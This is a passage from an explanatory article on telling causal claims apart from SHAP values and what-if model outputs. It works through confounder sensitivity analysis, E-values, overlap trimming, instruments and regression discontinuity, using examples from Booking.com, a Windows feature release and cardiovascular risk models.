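This calculation assumes that a 20-point reduction has the same effect whether drugs or exercise caused it, apart from any direct effects the analyst adds. It also requires a correct causal graph of how the three risk factors affect one another and the disease.

The combined model is well calibrated, but this is weak evidence for its causal component. To test predictions under treatments that patients didn't receive, Sperrin and colleagues had to construct the missing outcomes, and they did so using the same causal effects they had built into the model. They also tried a more independent check, which follows only patients who kept to one treatment and reweights them to represent everyone. The model looked miscalibrated on this check, but a few patients had enormous weights and the same method produced treatment effects in the wrong direction, so the check was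 unreliable. The case for the 10.7% therefore depends mainly on the earlier research and the graph, even though the model used millions of records.

### What a causal claim adds

A causal claim starts with a stated intervention. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis at the travel company Booking.com, using simulated data in place of the confidential records. The company wanted to know whether adding a product such as a taxi transfer to a hotel booking causes customers to make more hotel bookings in the next six months. The analysts defined the effect as an average over customers who had bought such a product. The effect of advertising taxis to everyone is a separate question, because both the intervention and the group of people are different.

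The team then drew causal graphs with help from people who knew the business. Season, the purpose of the trip and membership of the loyalty scheme could all influence both the purchase and later bookings, as could a customer's loyalty, which the company could measure only partly. Colleagues can object to a particular arrow in a causal graph or point out a missing one, which is hard to do with a list of SHAP values.

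The analyst also has to check overlap, because predictions without it are "pure extrapolation" (*Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations*, 2025). This check can exclude much of the data, as Young and Dillon (2026) show in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*. Microsoft had switched on a new Windows feature for a random sample of devices, while other users could choose to turn it on. The experiment therefore provided a benchmark for estimates based on users' own choices. Only 4.5% of devices in the second group had the feature. Young and Dillon dropped devices whose estimated chance of having it was below 2.6% or above 97.4%. This removed 32% of the sample, so their estimates apply only to the remaining devices.

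The estimator also matters. Young and Dillon tried five methods on a general measure of device performance, including plain linear regression and a doubly robust method with carefully tuned machine learning, and all five gave intervals containing the experimental result. But when they used poorly tuned models in the doubly robust method, the worst estimates were no better than a raw comparison of users with and without the feature.

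### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

In the discount example, an analyst who doesn't know about need can still work backwards from the observed association of −0.14. A hidden cause that adds 0.4 to the renewal probability would explain the whole association if it were 35 percentage points less common among discounted customers (0.14/0.4 = 0.35). The analyst should take that possibility seriously because the sales staff choose who gets a discount.

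For ratios, medical researchers often report the E-value. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), where RR is the risk ratio, or its inverse if the ratio is below 1. Lin and colleagues' weighted estimate for stopping smoking was 0.70. Its inverse is 1.43, which gives an E-value of about 2.2. To explain away the estimate, a hidden confounder would need risk ratios of at least 2.2 with both stopping smoking and the disease. But the interval around the estimate ran from 0.20 to 1.20, so chance alone could explain it.

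Bach and colleagues use a method that also works with machine learning. The largest possible bias is

C_Y × C_D × S.

Here C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the hidden confounder explains. C_D² equals R/(1 − R), where R is the confounder's share of the average odds of treatment, and the analyst computes S from the data. In the simulated Booking.com data, buying an extra product appeared to add 0.123 later bookings per customer. The robustness value was 5.391%, so a confounder that explains less than this share of both the outcome and the treatment can't reduce the estimate to zero. At that strength, C_Y × C_D is 0.232 × 0.239 = 0.055, so S must be about 0.123/0.055 = 2.2.

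Whether 5.391% is a lot depends on how much a realistic confounder could explain. The analysts used the membership variables as a benchmark, which resemble the missing information on loyalty. These variables explained 11% of the outcome but only 0.3% of the treatment. A confounder like them could produce a bias of about 0.33 × 0.055 × 2.2 = 0.04, and the reported lower bound was 0.084. The true effect in the simulation was 0.070, below that bound, so the actual confounding was stronger than the benchmark. The analysis correctly found a positive effect but overestimated its size.

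Young and Dillon found a more serious case. Their best estimate from the volunteers was that the Windows feature reduced the probability of the outcome it targeted by 54%, but the experiment gave 43%. Yet a confounder would have had to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome to bring the estimate to zero. For the general measure, where the estimate was correct, the equivalent figure was only 1.3%. The test measures how strong a confounder must be to bring the estimate to zero, so a large effect can pass easily even if its size is badly wrong. Young and Dillon recommend also testing against other values that matter to the decision, such as the treatment's cost. Another warning sign was that the recorded features barely predicted the targeted outcome.

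### Experiments, instruments and natural experiments

When the records lack a strong confounder, or the decision depends on an effect's exact size, modelling the same records better may not help. A randomised experiment is the most direct solution. Booking.com could not run one because it would have had to force customers to accept products they might not want.

The company could instead randomise an encouragement to buy a transfer. Suppose it shows a prominent taxi offer to a random half of its customers, and 30% of them buy a transfer, compared with 10% of the others. The customers shown the offer also make 0.014 more later bookings on average. If the offer affects later bookings only by persuading people to buy a transfer, the extra 20% of customers who buy one account for the whole difference, and the average effect on them is 0.014/0.20 = 0.07 later bookings each. Researchers call the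 random offer an instrument. This method needs no data on loyalty. But it measures the effect only for people whom the offer persuaded, assuming it put nobody off, and it fails if the offer itself reminds people to book hotels.

A rule can sometimes create a natural experiment. British guidelines recommend considering statins for people whose ten-year risk on the QRISK calculator exceeds 10%. Patients at 9.9% and 10.1% are nearly alike, so if many more of the second group take statins, a jump in outcomes at the threshold is evidence of the drugs' effect on patients near it. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method, called regression discontinuity, to models that change as new patients arrive, by comparing the scores that patients would have received from the same version of the model.

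Even a study with a good causal design needs to measure the outcome it makes claims about. *Exploring China's Clean Air Act and associated cardiovascular disease risk* uses a quasi-experiment to study a pollution policy, but its primary outcomes are ten-year risks predicted by a calculator. Such a study can show that a policy changed blood pressure and other inputs. To conclude that the policy prevented disease, one has to assume that changing those inputs changes real risk as the calculator predicts. A doctor who moves the slider in a what-if simulation makes the same assumption.

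### SHAP on a model of treatment effects

SHAP has a legitimate use in causal work if the model's output is already an estimated effect. Suppose a trial had randomly assigned the drug in the earlier recovery example. The drug's effect is +0.1 in severe illness and −0.3 in mild illness, averaging −0.1. For a severely ill patient, the SHAP value of severity in a model of these effects is 0.1 − (−0.1) = +0.2. This shows that the drug does better than average in patients like her, but not that making someone sicker would make the drug work better.

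Young and Dillon applied SHAP to the estimated effects of the Windows feature. Similar device characteristics accounted for the differences in effect among the volunteers and in the experiment. The groups also ranked in the same order by effect, although the volunteers' estimates were too large in every group. In the group with the strongest effect, the average reduction was 56 percentage points among the volunteers and 46 in the experiment. In the group with the weakest effect, it was 41 among the volunteers and 23 in the experiment. SHAP could therefore help decide whom to treat first, but it did not reveal that the volunteers' estimates were too large.

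The analyst should first test whether the effect varies at all. *Causal Forests in Practice* reports on a trial of a healthy food subsidy in Canada. The estimated effects differed from person to person, but a calibration test found no meaningful variation (P = 0.27). SHAP would still have ranked the features using those estimates.

The SHAP ranking also depends on whether risk reduction is measured in absolute or relative terms. Lin and colleagues' weighting method assumed that stopping smoking multiplies everyone's risk by 0.70. Because older people start with a higher risk, the median absolute reduction was 0.80 percentage points for people aged 50 or under and 1.98 for older people. SHAP values for these absolute reductions would give age a large share, even though the method assumes the same relative effect at every age.

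### Common claims about SHAP and what-if results

In the table, "false" means that the conclusion does not follow from the result, even if it happens to be true for other reasons.

| Sentence | Status | Reason or assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| "With an income of $56,000 in her record, the model would have approved her." | Supported | One what-if run can confirm it. |
| "Her discount accounts for −0.07 of the gap between her prediction and the average." | Supported | The analyst should name the value function and the background data. |
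| "The charge has a SHAP value of zero, so the model ignores it." | False | The charge may be at its average, or its contributions may cancel. |
| "Changing the entry for sex makes no difference, so the model treats men and women alike." | False | Other features may reveal sex. |
| "Albumin has a high SHAP value, so raising it will save lives." | False | Low albumin may be a result of the illness. |
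| "Albumin has a high SHAP value, so it may be worth testing in a trial." | Supported | This is a hypothesis, and other evidence should support it too. |
| "Giving everyone a discount would raise renewals by ten points." | Needs assumptions | The model must include every confounder and no mediators, have overlap and be accurate on edited records. |
| "Blood-pressure drugs would lower Jane's risk from 17.5% to 13.0%." | Needs assumptions | The effect from earlier research must apply to people like her. |
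| "She renewed because of the discount." | Needs assumptions | Even a perfect experiment leaves this open without further assumptions about the individual customer. |
| "The feature has a larger effect on heavily used devices." | Needs assumptions | Hidden confounding must not create the difference, and the variation must pass a test. |
| "Only a very strong confounder could reduce the effect to zero, so the estimate is accurate." | False | A weaker one can still make the size badly wrong. |
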